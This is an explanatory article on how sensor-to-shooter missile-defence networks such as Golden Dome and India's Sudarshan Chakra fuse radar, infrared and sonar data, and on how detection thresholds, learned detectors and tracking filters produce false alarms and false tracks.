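# Sensor-to-shooter data fusion across space, undersea and airborne sensors: how machine-learning processing can fail in a networked kill chain

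## What a sensor-to-shooter network is and who is building one

A sensor-to-shooter network uses data links to connect sensors, computers and weapons, so that a weapon in one place can fire at a target found by a sensor in another. Most air defences in service today are closed packages instead. A battery of the American Patriot system, for example, has its own radar, control post and missiles. In a network, a satellite might first report the target, an aircraft's radar might follow it, and a battery whose own radar has detected nothing might fire. Lt. Gen. John Rafferty, who heads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, called this "any sensor, best shooter" in October 2026, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026).

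The kill chain is the military term for the sequence of detecting a target, identifying it, firing at it and checking the result. The United States and India are each trying to build a network that runs this chain across an entire country, and both expect artificial intelligence to do part of the processing. Much of the interest and worry concerns learned models, software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. Engineers mostly have to check these models by running them on test cases and looking at the output, whereas they can check a written rule by reading it.

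### One missile, from first detection to launch

Suppose a submarine fires a cruise missile, a small pilotless jet with a warhead, from 500 kilometres off a defended coast. The missile flies 30 metres above the sea at 250 metres a second and arrives in a little over half an hour. These are round numbers and don't describe a real weapon, but the stages are the usual ones in air defence.

The first hint may come before the launch. Hydrophones, which are underwater microphones, pick up the sound of the submarine's machinery. The differences in when the sound reaches each hydrophone give a bearing, a line along which the submarine lies. The bearing is enough to point other sensors at that stretch of ocean, which engineers call cueing, but it is not precise enough to aim a missile.

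At launch, a booster rocket pushes the missile up and burns for a few seconds. A satellite with an infrared camera, which measures heat, may register the flame as a bright spot. The camera gives a direction but no distance, so software works out the position from where the line of sight meets the Earth's surface, or by using a second satellite's view from a different angle. The result is a detection, which is a sensor report that something may be present at a place and time. The report is uncertain because sunlit cloud and gas flares also make bright spots, unwanted returns that engineers call clutter. Infrared satellites contribute far more against long-range ballistic missiles, whose boosters burn for minutes. The 2026 US defence budget provides roughly $1.4 billion for a new generation of warning satellites and $1.7 billion for missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, according to Air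 & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*.

Once the booster drops away, the missile's small jet engine gives off little heat, so radar takes over the tracking. A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. The range is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between pulse and echo, so an echo after two milliseconds means an object 300 kilometres away. The direction comes from where the antenna points. A higher radar can detect a low-flying missile from farther away, because radar beams travel nearly straight while the Earth curves. A radar on a 30-metre mast cannot detect this missile until it is about 45 kilometres away, three minutes from impact. An aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of more than 400 kilometres, but its radar points down at the sea and also picks up unwanted echoes from the waves, known as clutter.

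Tracking software then links successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. For each track it computes a covariance, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is and in which directions. Radar usually measures range much more accurately than angle. At 300 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the missile's estimated position about 500 metres sideways, while the range may be accurate to tens of metres, so the region where the missile probably lies is a long, thin ellipse across the line of sight. A second radar viewing the missile from another direction produces an ellipse with a different orientation, and the missile should be where the two overlap. Much of the value of fusion, the combining of data from several sensors into one estimate or picture, comes from narrowing down the position in this way.

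Fusion requires registration and data association. Registration aligns the sensors to a common reference for position, direction and time. Without it, their reports would show the same missile in different places. Data association means deciding which detections belong to which track, and which tracks from different sensors are the same object. Association mistakes can produce a false track, which corresponds to no real object or joins detections from different objects.

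The software must next identify the object. Friendly military aircraft automatically answer a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A missile does not answer, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, so the software also weighs speed, height, course and the character of the echo. A learned model may turn these into a label with a score, such as "cruise missile, 0.97". The score's reliability depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration measured in trials may not hold in war if there is a distribution shift, meaning that the data the model receives in use differs from its training data.

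Software then works out which interceptors can reach the missile in time and proposes one. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and fires with nobody in a position to intervene. After launch, the network keeps sending the interceptor updated estimates of the target's position, usually until a seeker in the interceptor's nose can take over. The sensors then check whether the target has been destroyed. Every step adds latency, the delay between an event and the moment the system can act on data about it. In four seconds, the cruise missile moves a kilometre from its recorded position, and a ballistic warhead travelling at seven kilometres a second moves 28 kilometres.

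### What undersea sensors add

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so the noise of a launch 150 kilometres from a hydrophone takes 100 seconds to arrive. By then the missile in the example has flown 25 kilometres through air, where the hydrophone cannot track it. Sending the data onward is also slow, because radio barely penetrates seawater and the report has to travel by cable or through a buoy or vessel at the surface. A defender can use undersea data to detect a submarine and roughly locate it, but seldom to guide an interceptor.

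The US Navy's "seabed to space" concept uses undersea sensors in much this way. In a Naval Postgraduate School study, *All-Domain Sensor Network Orchestration from Seabed-to-Space*, Scrofani and Miller (2021) modelled a long-range attack on enemy ships. Seabed sensors gave the tip-off, satellites searched and tracked, and the last stage might still need unmanned aircraft and boats close to the target. Scrofani and Miller judged the scenario, which involved more than 200 network transactions in 24 hours, complex but feasible if the relay satellites were available nearly all the time. They warned that delays between sensing and fusion can reduce what some combinations of sensors contribute. The results come from a computer model of a single scenario, and ships move slowly enough to allow much more time than missile defence does.

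The same phrase has since appeared in missile defence. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced a centre for prototyping Golden Dome's command and control, using existing systems designed to connect sensors and shooters "from seabed to space". The phrase describes what the company's products can link, so undersea data may not feed Golden Dome. US officials usually speak of sensors on land, in the air and in space.

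### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the Pentagon in January 2025 to plan a shield for the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles. Gen. Michael Guetlein of the Space Force manages the programme and reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, while Rafferty's command leads on operations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully meets the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein objects that outsiders do not understand the architecture, but the Pentagon has refused the budget office's requests for briefings on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

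Command and control, which Guetlein calls the "glue layer", is the part that matters most here. Gen. Gregory Guillot of US Northern Command has described the task as combining "probably a dozen or more" separate control systems on one screen that covers a missile's flight from boost to final descent. A consortium of nine companies is writing the software. *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that six firms formed the group themselves in about September 2025, each with its own contract, and that the Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The members decide who builds what and can vote out a member that falls behind, though Guetlein's chief engineer makes the final decision. The government owns the technical baseline and acts as lead integrator. Press reports collected in *Anduril, Palantir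 Join Golden Dome Software Effort* (Thomas, 2026) name Anduril, Palantir, Aalyria, Scale AI and Swoop as other members.

By March 2026 the consortium had given a live demonstration. Guetlein said it showed the new network to be "comparable" to what the Army and the Missile Defense Agency already had, a modest claim for a system meant to replace a patchwork. In August his deputy, Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson, said there had been two live-fire exercises in the previous eight months and that the programme had deliberately waited until afterwards, as AFCEA's *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports. One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that it aimed to validate software and new links between sensors and shooters. In November Marcia Holmes, the programme's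 deputy director, said the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors". DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details of the tests remain scarce, which leaves outsiders little basis for checking her assessment.

The programme has two stages, which Guetlein calls Epic 1 and Epic 2. The first, due by 2028, connects mostly existing equipment to defend against two limited threats, an attack by a "rogue" state and a surprise strike meant to kill the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons, quantum systems and new sensors and communications, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. A Pentagon official gave summer 2028 as the target for initial capability, though Military Times reports that officials are aiming for an early version by the end of 2027. It is unclear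 what the first stage will contain, but Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests it could be little more than the existing interceptor site in Alaska, with Patriot and longer-range THAAD batteries and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear command.

The programme has three main operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida. Executive Gov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* reported in October 2026 that planners had not yet decided what each would do. The competition to build interceptors that wait in orbit has also narrowed. Guetlein said in August that all the companies looked set to pass its first test, though he had not seen the results. On 1 December, Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*, citing Bloomberg's sources,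 reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two others from the group writing software to manage the interceptor satellites, after they fell short at that stage. SpaceX still works on other Golden Dome satellites and on the shield's underlying software.

### Mission Sudarshan Chakra

India's programme is younger, and less of it is public. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it on 15 August 2025, with a target date of 2035. Later that month the Chief of Defence Staff, Gen. Anil Chauhan, gave the fullest official description so far of its sensors. He said it would need ground, air, maritime, undersea and space sensors, and a "colossal amount of integration" to produce "a very fused picture", according to ThePrint's *'A sword & a shield'* (2025). He did not say what the undersea sensors would do, but given the physics described above, they would probably mainly warn of submarines.

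India already has parts of such a network. During Operation Sindoor, its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, the air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System linked radars and weapons into a common picture and coordinated fire from several types of missile against incoming drones, rockets and missiles. *Inside Mission Sudarshan Chakra* (Indian Defense News, 2026), which gives this account in a summary of the Times of India, credits the networking and does not mention machine-learning models. The weapons are still arriving, with a fourth squadron of Russian-made S-400 long-range missiles delivered in June 2026 and a fifth expected in early 2027. In August 2025, India also tested two short-range missiles and a directed-energy weapon together as one system off the coast of Odisha.

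No official Indian architecture is public. The book *Mission Sudarshan Chakra* (Chinoy and Minhas, 2026) offers "conceivable" designs by retired officers and scientists, and its editors call it a parallel effort to the government's own. It is useful as informed opinion about what India might build.

### Where learned models come in

Guetlein gave the clearest statement of present use in August 2026, when he said that Golden Dome, which is still under construction, was using AI "primarily" to bring together data from military, commercial, civil and some allied sensors, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). He also indicated that AI would be used along the rest of the chain, listing later steps such as picking the best weapon for each threat, closing the fire-control loop and assessing the damage,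 and saying that all of it needs AI. He did not specify what he meant by "AI", which can refer to a learned model or to an optimisation routine with every rule written by hand.

Other uses are still only planned. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was seeking software to fuse video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports into a running account of space and missile threats. Its request, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), says existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", which is a data-association problem. The new software should show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should give each alert a confidence score and support workflows with a person in the loop, on the loop or absent. India's plans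 are vaguer. Chauhan said that AI, including large language models, "will be essential", but did not say which stage would use it.

Guetlein wants operators to be able to set the degree of automation in the decision to fire anywhere "from none to fully automated", and in September he spoke of moving towards more automation as an attack speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, searched its contract awards for the rule that would connect a sensor's report to a shot, or a test of such a rule, and found neither (*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, 2026). Their article is an opinion piece, and their search would not have found secret contracts.

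Neither government has published which stages rely on learned models, what data those models were trained on or how often they are wrong. Some members of Congress consider even the general information on Golden Dome inadequate, and the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires an annual report on the system's architecture, cost and schedule. Until more is public, anyone studying how the processing might fail has to rely on open research and the accident records of older systems.

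## How sensor signals become detections, and where false alarms come from

Radar receivers, infrared cameras and hydrophones record a signal even when no target is present, because their electronics generate noise and the sea, clouds and land add clutter. Processing software therefore divides each sensor's output into cells and decides whether the reading in each is high enough to report as a detection. A radar cell is a patch of sea at one distance and direction, a camera cell is a pixel, and a sonar cell is usually one bearing and one frequency over some stretch of time. Under the simplest rule, the software reports every cell above a set threshold and discards the rest.

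### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the detection threshold catches weaker targets but produces more false alarms, which are detections where there is no target. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) gives figures for an infrared satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. The design allows a false-alarm probability of one in a million, which requires a threshold of 4.75 times the noise's standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. The exhaust plume of an intercontinental missile produces a signal 780,000 times the noise, far above any sensible threshold. The airframe of an SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, produces a signal 7.8 times the noise, enough for detection 99.9% of the time. A civilian jet engine's signal is only 0.78 times the noise, so the satellite practically never detects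 it. A threshold low enough to catch that engine half the time would also produce false alarms in about a fifth of measurements where there is no target.

Sensors test so many cells that even a tiny false-alarm probability per cell can produce many false detections. A radar that tests one million cells a second at a false-alarm probability of one in a million produces one false detection a second on average, or about 86,400 a day. At one in 100 million, it produces about 864 a day but misses more real targets. If receiver noise is the only background, reaching that lower probability means raising the threshold by a third, from 13.8 to 18.4 times the average noise power. For a target whose fluctuating echo averages 20 times the noise power, the chance of detection on each look then falls from 52% to 42%. Tracking software can later throw out most isolated false detections, but a few that happen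 to line up from scan to scan can start a false track.

In a network, the same few operators and computers receive every sensor's false alarms. *Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (Mosalli, Blouin and Aghdam, 2026) treats the total as a budget to divide among the sensors. In its model, six underwater sensors guard a channel 120 kilometres wide and are allowed six false alarms an hour in total. Each sensor makes a decision every five seconds, so with equal thresholds it is allowed one false alarm in 720 decisions. An intruder taking the best route through then has a 4.8% chance of escaping detection. Letting the thresholds differ between sensors cuts this to 3.0% with the same total of false alarms. With equal thresholds, the network would have to allow about ten false alarms an hour to match that.

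Mosalli and colleagues also report that, in a simulated ocean with idealized noise, their formula understates the true false-alarm probability by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. The six alarms an hour would therefore be nine or more. The formula approximates the noise with a bell curve, but false alarms come from the extreme tail of the distribution, where a small error in the assumed shape makes a large difference to the count.

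### The constant-false-alarm-rate method

A fixed threshold works only if the background stays the same, but the background at sea changes with wind, distance and beam direction. Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detectors therefore adjust the threshold for each cell. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, describes CFAR as the most widely adopted family of detectors of its kind.

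The basic version is cell averaging. To test a cell, the software measures the power in *N* neighbouring cells, skipping the closest ones in case the target's own echo has spilled into them. It averages the neighbours to estimate the background and multiplies the average by a factor *α*. If the background is ordinary noise with the same average power in every cell, the factor for a wanted false-alarm probability *P* is

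*α* = *N*(*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1).

With 32 neighbours and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, *α* is about 17.3. With unlimited neighbours it would fall to 13.8, the value for a perfectly known background. *α* has to be higher with 32 neighbours because they give only an estimate of the background. If rising wind doubles the strength of all the echoes, the threshold also doubles and the false-alarm rate stays the same.

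The method assumes that the neighbouring cells are a fair sample of the background in the cell under test. At a coastline, half of them may be calm water while the tested cell holds a rocky shore, so the threshold comes out too low. A second aircraft in the neighbouring cells raises the average and can hide the one in the tested cell.

Spiky clutter causes a more general failure. Breaking waves return brief, strong echoes, which radar engineers often describe with the K-distribution. It multiplies ordinary random noise by a local strength that varies from place to place, so the average of the neighbouring cells is a poor guide to the height of the next spike. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fairly spiky version, in which the local strength follows a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of one. If that strength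 varies independently from cell to cell, a threshold at 13.8 times the average, which ought to give one false alarm per million cells, gives about 2,100. To get back to one, the threshold would have to rise to about 60 times the average, and the radar would miss many of the targets it could detect over a calm sea.

Engineers have built CFAR detectors around the K-distribution and other models of spiky clutter, and these do better when the model fits. But real sea echoes also contain receiver noise, and Rouzoumka and colleagues point out that the mixture can disrupt false-alarm control even in detectors designed for spiky clutter.

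### What sets off false detections

By the satellite figures above, a large missile launch stands out clearly from sensor noise. An infrared satellite's false alarms are more likely to come from bright clutter, such as sunlit cloud, glint off water, wildfires and gas flares. Sunlight on high clouds set off the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983. Charged particles striking the detector also leave bright dots. Software can remove steady sources by subtracting one frame from the next, but if the camera's aim wobbles by a fraction of a pixel, the edges of bright clouds shift and leave streaks. From low orbit, the civilian jet engine's signal would be about 900 times stronger, well above the sensor noise, but it would be hard to pick out from the warm ground or cloud underneath.

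An airborne radar looking down at the sea uses the Doppler effect to separate targets from waves. An object approaching at speed *v* raises the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/*λ*, where *λ* is the radar's wavelength. With a wavelength of three centimetres, a missile closing at 250 metres a second shifts the echo by about 17 kilohertz, while waves moving at a few metres a second shift it by a few hundred hertz. Targets are harder to separate from waves in practice because the aircraft's own motion spreads the sea's echoes over a range of frequencies, and an object crossing the line of sight has almost no shift relative to the sea around it. Birds, road traffic near the coast and wind-turbine blades also move, so their echoes can pass the Doppler filter, and a detector that is working properly then reports objects the defender doesn't care about.

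Passive sonar only listens, so anything noisy can trigger it. A merchant ship's engines, pumps and propellers make many of the same sounds as a submarine's. In warm shallow water the loudest background is often snapping shrimp, whose claws produce sharp cracks. *Dolphin broadband transient vocalization detection in impulsive ambient noise* (Vishnu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how these cracks defeat detectors that look for bursts of energy, because dolphin clicks are also short, loud and spread over many frequencies. Propeller cavitation, the collapse of bubbles around the blades, causes similar confusion. A navy listening for brief mechanical sounds would face the same problem.

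Their recordings also show why detecting rare events requires a very low false-alarm rate. They collected 54.2 months of sound around Singapore and list 325 detected signals. If the recorders ran continuously, they captured about 285 million half-second windows, the length the detector examines. A false-alarm probability of one in a million per window would produce about 285 false detections, nearly as many as the signals listed.

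### Replacing the threshold with a learned model

A learned detector examines a larger piece of data at once, such as a whole radar map or half a second of sound, and computes a score for the presence of a target. It still uses a threshold, but applies it to this score. Engineers usually train the detector on examples labeled "target" or "no target", adjusting the network's internal weights until the scores match the labels. The trained detector can use patterns that the strength of a single cell does not reveal, such as the rhythm of a series of clicks.

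Engineers can calculate a cell-averaging detector's false-alarm probability from its threshold, but for a learned detector they have to run it on target-free data and count the false alarms. *CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) showed that training a detector only to make as few errors as possible does not generally keep its false-alarm rate constant when the noise level changes. The paper's remedy is to add a penalty during training when the detector's scores for target-free data differ between noise levels. Engineers can adjust the penalty to trade accuracy against a steadier false-alarm rate.

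Models can also learn the wrong cue from their training data. Vishnu and colleagues warn that if training clips with dolphins are louder on average than those without, a network may just learn to respond to loudness. They mixed clean calls into noise at controlled levels to prevent this, and added examples of noise that resembles a call.

*Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (Sweeney, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned detector with cell averaging on weak targets at sea. The researchers, from RMIT University in Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, simulated the maps that an airborne scanning radar produces, with K-distributed clutter and targets that spread over several cells. The targets' average returns were 3, 5 or 8 decibels above the average clutter (about 2, 3.2 or 6.3 times as strong, by the paper's definition).

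Their detector is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, which relates every part of the map to every other part. They trained it on 12,000 simulated maps and checked it on another 3,000, with equal numbers of maps for each target strength and for no target. The network highlights likely target positions, and the software keeps those scoring above 0.1 and merges adjacent ones into single detections. The cell-averaging detector ran at a false-alarm probability of 0.001. Both detectors fed the same tracking software in 100 simulated runs of 50 maps with three well-separated targets. The error measure combined errors in position with errors in the number of targets. In some runs the researchers gave the tracker the targets' starting points, and in others the tracker estimated them from the detections.

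At 8 decibels, both detectors produced tracks quickly when the tracker had the starting points. Without them, the transformer produced tracks sooner and more accurately than cell averaging. At 5 decibels, the transformer did better without the starting points than cell averaging did with them. At 3 decibels, cell averaging rarely found all three targets even with the starting points, while the transformer still tracked them with low error. On maps with no targets, the two methods produced false tracks at similar rates, so the transformer's advantage did not come from reporting targets everywhere. Cell averaging produced fewer false tracks when the tracker had the starting points. The transformer took longer to process each map, at 0.66 seconds compared with 0.27 for cell averaging.

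This is good evidence that a network can find targets in K-distributed clutter that cell averaging misses, but cell averaging is a weak baseline there. Sweeney and colleagues did not compare the transformer with a CFAR detector designed for the K-distribution. They also set the tracker to assume a 98% chance of detecting each target on every scan. That was far too high for cell averaging at 3 decibels, and a tracker with this setting soon drops a target that its detector misses. The training and test maps came from the same simulator, with the same three target strengths. Sweeney and colleagues did not test the network on rain, coastlines, ships' wakes or a sea that doesn't follow the K-distribution, and they give no detection or false-alarm rates for real data.

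Other radar experiments suggest that these gaps matter. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), a neural network did worse than a matched filter with cell averaging when trained on baseline data. Adding empty examples and other difficult cases to the training data made the network clearly better than the filter, though the filter still found more of the faintest echoes.

Rouzoumka and colleagues tested a learned detector on two recordings of real sea clutter from the South African coast. They trained it only on clutter, so it flags whatever it reproduces badly. At most Doppler shifts, it detected weaker targets than the classical methods did. On the unprocessed recordings, it did worse than the best classical detector when the target had no Doppler shift and was hardest to separate from the sea, and they call it "clearly miscalibrated" on one of them. After they evened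 out the local clutter statistics, a combination of the network and a classical detector gave the best results on both recordings. These tests used a false-alarm probability of 0.01, which would mean 10,000 false detections a second in the million-cell radar. They do not show how the detectors would rank at a probability of one in a million.

### Learned detectors in sonar and satellite infrared

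The closest sonar counterpart is a system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Signals to Evidence*. It feeds processed sound from a ring of 32 hydrophones into a small language model, which writes a report on whether a target is present and where. They tested it by adding simulated targets to a background made partly from real ocean recordings. The system found all 1,440 targets, including those with a thousandth of the noise's power, and raised no false alarms in 288 two-minute recordings without a target.

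The position estimates make this result look less general. Of the 1,440 bearings, 1,420 were exactly right and the other 20 were off by exactly 15 degrees, the spacing between the simulated target positions. The system had trained on the same positions, so it had probably learned to pick from a list of 24 directions. Its distance estimates were off by 8.8 kilometres on average, whereas always answering 7.5 kilometres would have given an average error of 6.8 kilometres. The system raised no false alarms in 288 recordings, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about seven a day if it made a decision every two minutes. Li and colleagues did not compare the system with a conventional detector, and they left tests at sea to future work.

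In *Sea-Scan*, Tian, Raj and colleagues (2026) used only real data, though their targets were surface ships. They turned a 120-kilometre telecommunications cable between Wales and Dublin into a line of acoustic sensors by measuring how sound strains the glass fibre, and recorded for 35 days. Their model detected 444 of 454 ship crossings in the test set and triggered falsely on 9 of 454 quiet windows, each covering half an hour and five kilometres of cable. The offshore part of the cable yields more than 1,000 such windows a day, so this 2% rate would mean about 20 false triggers daily, compared with about 43 real crossings.

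Some of those false triggers may have been real ships. The team counted a window as quiet if no ship was broadcasting its position within ten kilometres. The model flagged 42 of the 4,343 quiet windows. The team found ship-like tones in the recordings and presented these windows as possible vessels sailing with their transponders off. The nine "false" triggers presumably belong to the same group. A navy looking for vessels that are trying to hide would have the same trouble deciding which alarms were false.

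Satellite infrared has the least public evidence. *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026) tests a network that searches for small moving targets across several frames, using a dataset of 200 sequences and 91,022 images. The images come from real satellites, but the dataset's makers simulated the satellite's motion, so it may not reproduce the wobble that makes cloud edges flicker. Researchers in this field also count false alarms differently. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025) defines the rate as false pixels divided by all pixels and reports it in millionths. At a rate of one millionth, a camera taking ten one-megapixel images a second would produce 864,000 false pixels a day.

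Average false-alarm rates over a test collection also hide differences between scenes, so they would give little warning that a detector will raise many false alarms over a particular bank of cloud. *SANet* (2026) compares several networks on general infrared images. The learned detectors mostly raise fewer false alarms than traditional methods, but one network that raises none in one cluttered scene raises many in another that looks about as difficult.

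### Naval demonstrations in 2026

Navies are already testing automated undersea detection. At RIMPAC 2026, a multinational exercise off Hawaii, two US Navy MH-60R helicopters carried SensorMAX, a machine-learning model that monitors sound from sonobuoys (floating hydrophones that aircraft drop into the sea). According to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), a crew could manage eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before. When the system picked up a new sound, operators labelled it, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent the update to the helicopter in flight.

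The company says this detects threats "faster and more effectively than traditional methods" but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison. Quick retraining makes these figures more important, because every update can change how the model responds to sounds it previously handled well. Operators could check for this by replaying stored recordings through the new version before deploying it, but the announcement doesn't describe such a step.

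*Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (Seapower, 2026) is Anduril's press release about an Australian, British and American demonstration. A sonar called Sea Spear picked up underwater drones, and Anduril's software passed the tracks to a Navy operations centre within seconds. Anduril says the sonar "consistently detected" medium and large drones, but does not give the number of attempts, misses or false alerts, or say whether the sonar used a learned model. Anduril also argues that harbours need protection from small drones, but reports no detections of them.

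The developers of an earlier system published a figure for uptime. In a US Navy-funded trial off California, an uncrewed vessel towing a sonar ran for 26 days and was working more than 96% of the time, according to Seapower's *Sea-Air-Space* (2025). Uptime measures how reliably the equipment runs at sea, so a sonar that often raises false alarms can still have high uptime. Error rates matter particularly for a system like the one at Lanternfish, whose selling point was an "operator-free alert", because no sonar operator screens the detections before they appear on the Navy's display.

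## How detections become tracks, and how false tracks form

Tracking software builds tracks from successive scans, each of which is one sweep of the sensor across its area. On each scan, the software predicts where every known object should appear, matches a detection to each and corrects its estimates. Any leftover detections may be clutter or the first sign of a new object.

### The Kalman filter

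Most trackers predict and correct with some version of the Kalman filter, a method from 1960. The filter stores an estimate of the object's state, usually its position and velocity, together with a covariance. For a position in one dimension, the covariance is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose a filter is following a missile's distance along a line, and after the last scan the variance was 20 square metres, a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres. The predict step moves the estimate forward at the missile's estimated speed. It also adds variance, because the missile may have sped up or slowed down since. If it adds 80, the prediction might be 1,000 metres with a variance of 100. The radar then measures 1,020 metres, with a variance of 25. The update step moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement, by a fraction called the Kalman gain:

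*K* = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance) = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8.

The new estimate is 1,000 + 0.8 × 20 = 1,016 metres. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 100 = 20, lower than the variance of either the prediction or the measurement. The next predict step adds 80 to the variance again, and the cycle repeats. Real trackers do the same arithmetic with matrices, which lets a series of position measurements also improve the velocity estimate.

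No method has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter if the assumptions set out in *Optimization or Architecture* (Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor, 2023) hold. The object's motion and the sensor's readings must follow known linear equations, the random errors must be independent from one moment to the next, and the filter must have the right variances for those errors. Radar tracking routinely breaks these assumptions because targets turn and because a radar measures range and angle, which don't convert linearly into map coordinates.

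The variances are the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose engineers tuned the filter for smooth flight, and it computes a prediction variance of 4 when the real figure is 100. The gain drops to 4/29, or 0.14, and the estimate moves less than 3 metres towards the measurement. The errors are now larger than before, with a standard deviation of 8.6 metres, but the filter calculates a smaller one than before, only 1.9 metres.

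Engineers can check for this by squaring the gap between each measurement and its prediction, then dividing by the variance the filter expects for that gap. The average should be about 1 for each measured quantity. In the badly tuned filter it is 125/29, or 4.3. This check, called the normalized innovation squared, does not require the missile's true position, so a system could run it in service. A companion check uses the true error, so it is mostly limited to trials in which the target carries precise instruments.

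Trackers often use an interacting multiple model (IMM) filter for targets that manoeuvre. It runs several Kalman filters side by side, for example one each for steady flight, acceleration and turning, and gives most weight to whichever has recently predicted best.

### Matching detections to tracks

The filter's variance also determines which detections the software considers for a track. The software draws a gate around the predicted position and ignores detections outside it. In the example, with the correct variances, the gap between the predicted and detected positions has a standard deviation of 11 metres. A gate of three standard deviations extends 34 metres either way and excludes only 0.3% of real detections. The overconfident filter's gate extends only 16 metres either way and excludes 15% of real detections, including the one at 1,020 metres.

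A manoeuvre makes this worse. If the missile begins to accelerate at 30 metres per second squared, it is 15 metres from its predicted position after one second and 60 metres after two. Its detections soon fall outside the overconfident filter's gate, and the track coasts along the old course until the software deletes it. The rejected detections may start a second track. If they do, the display shows two missiles until the first track is deleted, then one missile with a new track number and no history. Engineers call the first fault a duplicate track and the second a broken track.

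A very wide gate avoids that problem but lets in more clutter and more detections from neighbouring targets. The software then has to choose between them.

Nearest neighbour, the rule that needs the least computation, gives the track the closest detection in the gate. It works well when targets are far apart and clutter is thin. But if one false detection lies at a random place inside the 34-metre gate, it will be closer than the real one about a quarter of the time. A few wrong choices in a row can pull the track onto clutter or another aircraft.

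As *State Estimation* (2026) explains, joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) updates a track with a sum of all the plausible detections, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. Suppose the software assigns a probability of 0.6 to a detection 20 metres beyond the prediction, 0.3 to one 10 metres short of it, and 0.1 to neither being the target. The combined gap is 0.6 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 9 metres, and a gain of 0.8 moves the estimate by 7.2 metres. A wrong detection does less damage because it never gets the full weight. To find the probabilities, though, the software has to consider all the tracks together. If five detections all fall within the gates of all five tracks, there are 1,546 possible ways to pair them, including those that leave some tracks without a detection.

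JPDA has trouble with targets that fly close together. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tracks of two such targets drift towards each other because each track partly averages in the other's detections. The tracks can become indistinguishable, so two missiles may look like one. Conventional JPDA also assumes that the number of targets is already known.

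Multiple-hypothesis tracking (MHT) postpones deciding which detections belong to which target. It keeps many complete explanations of the data, such as "these four detections are one aircraft and that one is clutter", and scores each as new scans arrive. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (2020) describes the usual scheme, in which a track's score compares the probability that one target produced all its detections with the probability that the background did. An explanation that scores poorly at first can score best later, so MHT is good at resolving brief confusion.

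Comparing every possible explanation takes a lot of computation. Two scans of the five-target example already allow about 2.4 million combinations, so practical systems discard unlikely explanations and fix the oldest decisions after a set number of scans. If the correct explanation is among those discarded, the tracker can't recover it. The best explanation can also change completely from one scan to the next, and an operator would see tracks jump or their past courses change.

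When targets are close together, MHT tends to push their tracks apart, whereas JPDA tends to merge them. Kropfreiter and colleagues call the MHT error repulsion. When the detections of two neighbouring aircraft overlap, the likeliest assignment tends to give the left-hand detection to the left-hand track every time, which pushes the two position estimates apart. If the aircraft cross, their tracks more often appear to bounce off each other. Each track then follows the wrong aircraft, an error called a track swap. Any label attached earlier, such as "airliner", stays with the track and ends up on the wrong aircraft. In three simulated cases, they found that belief propagation, a newer method that computes association probabilities by passing messages around a graph, mostly avoided both merging and repulsion.

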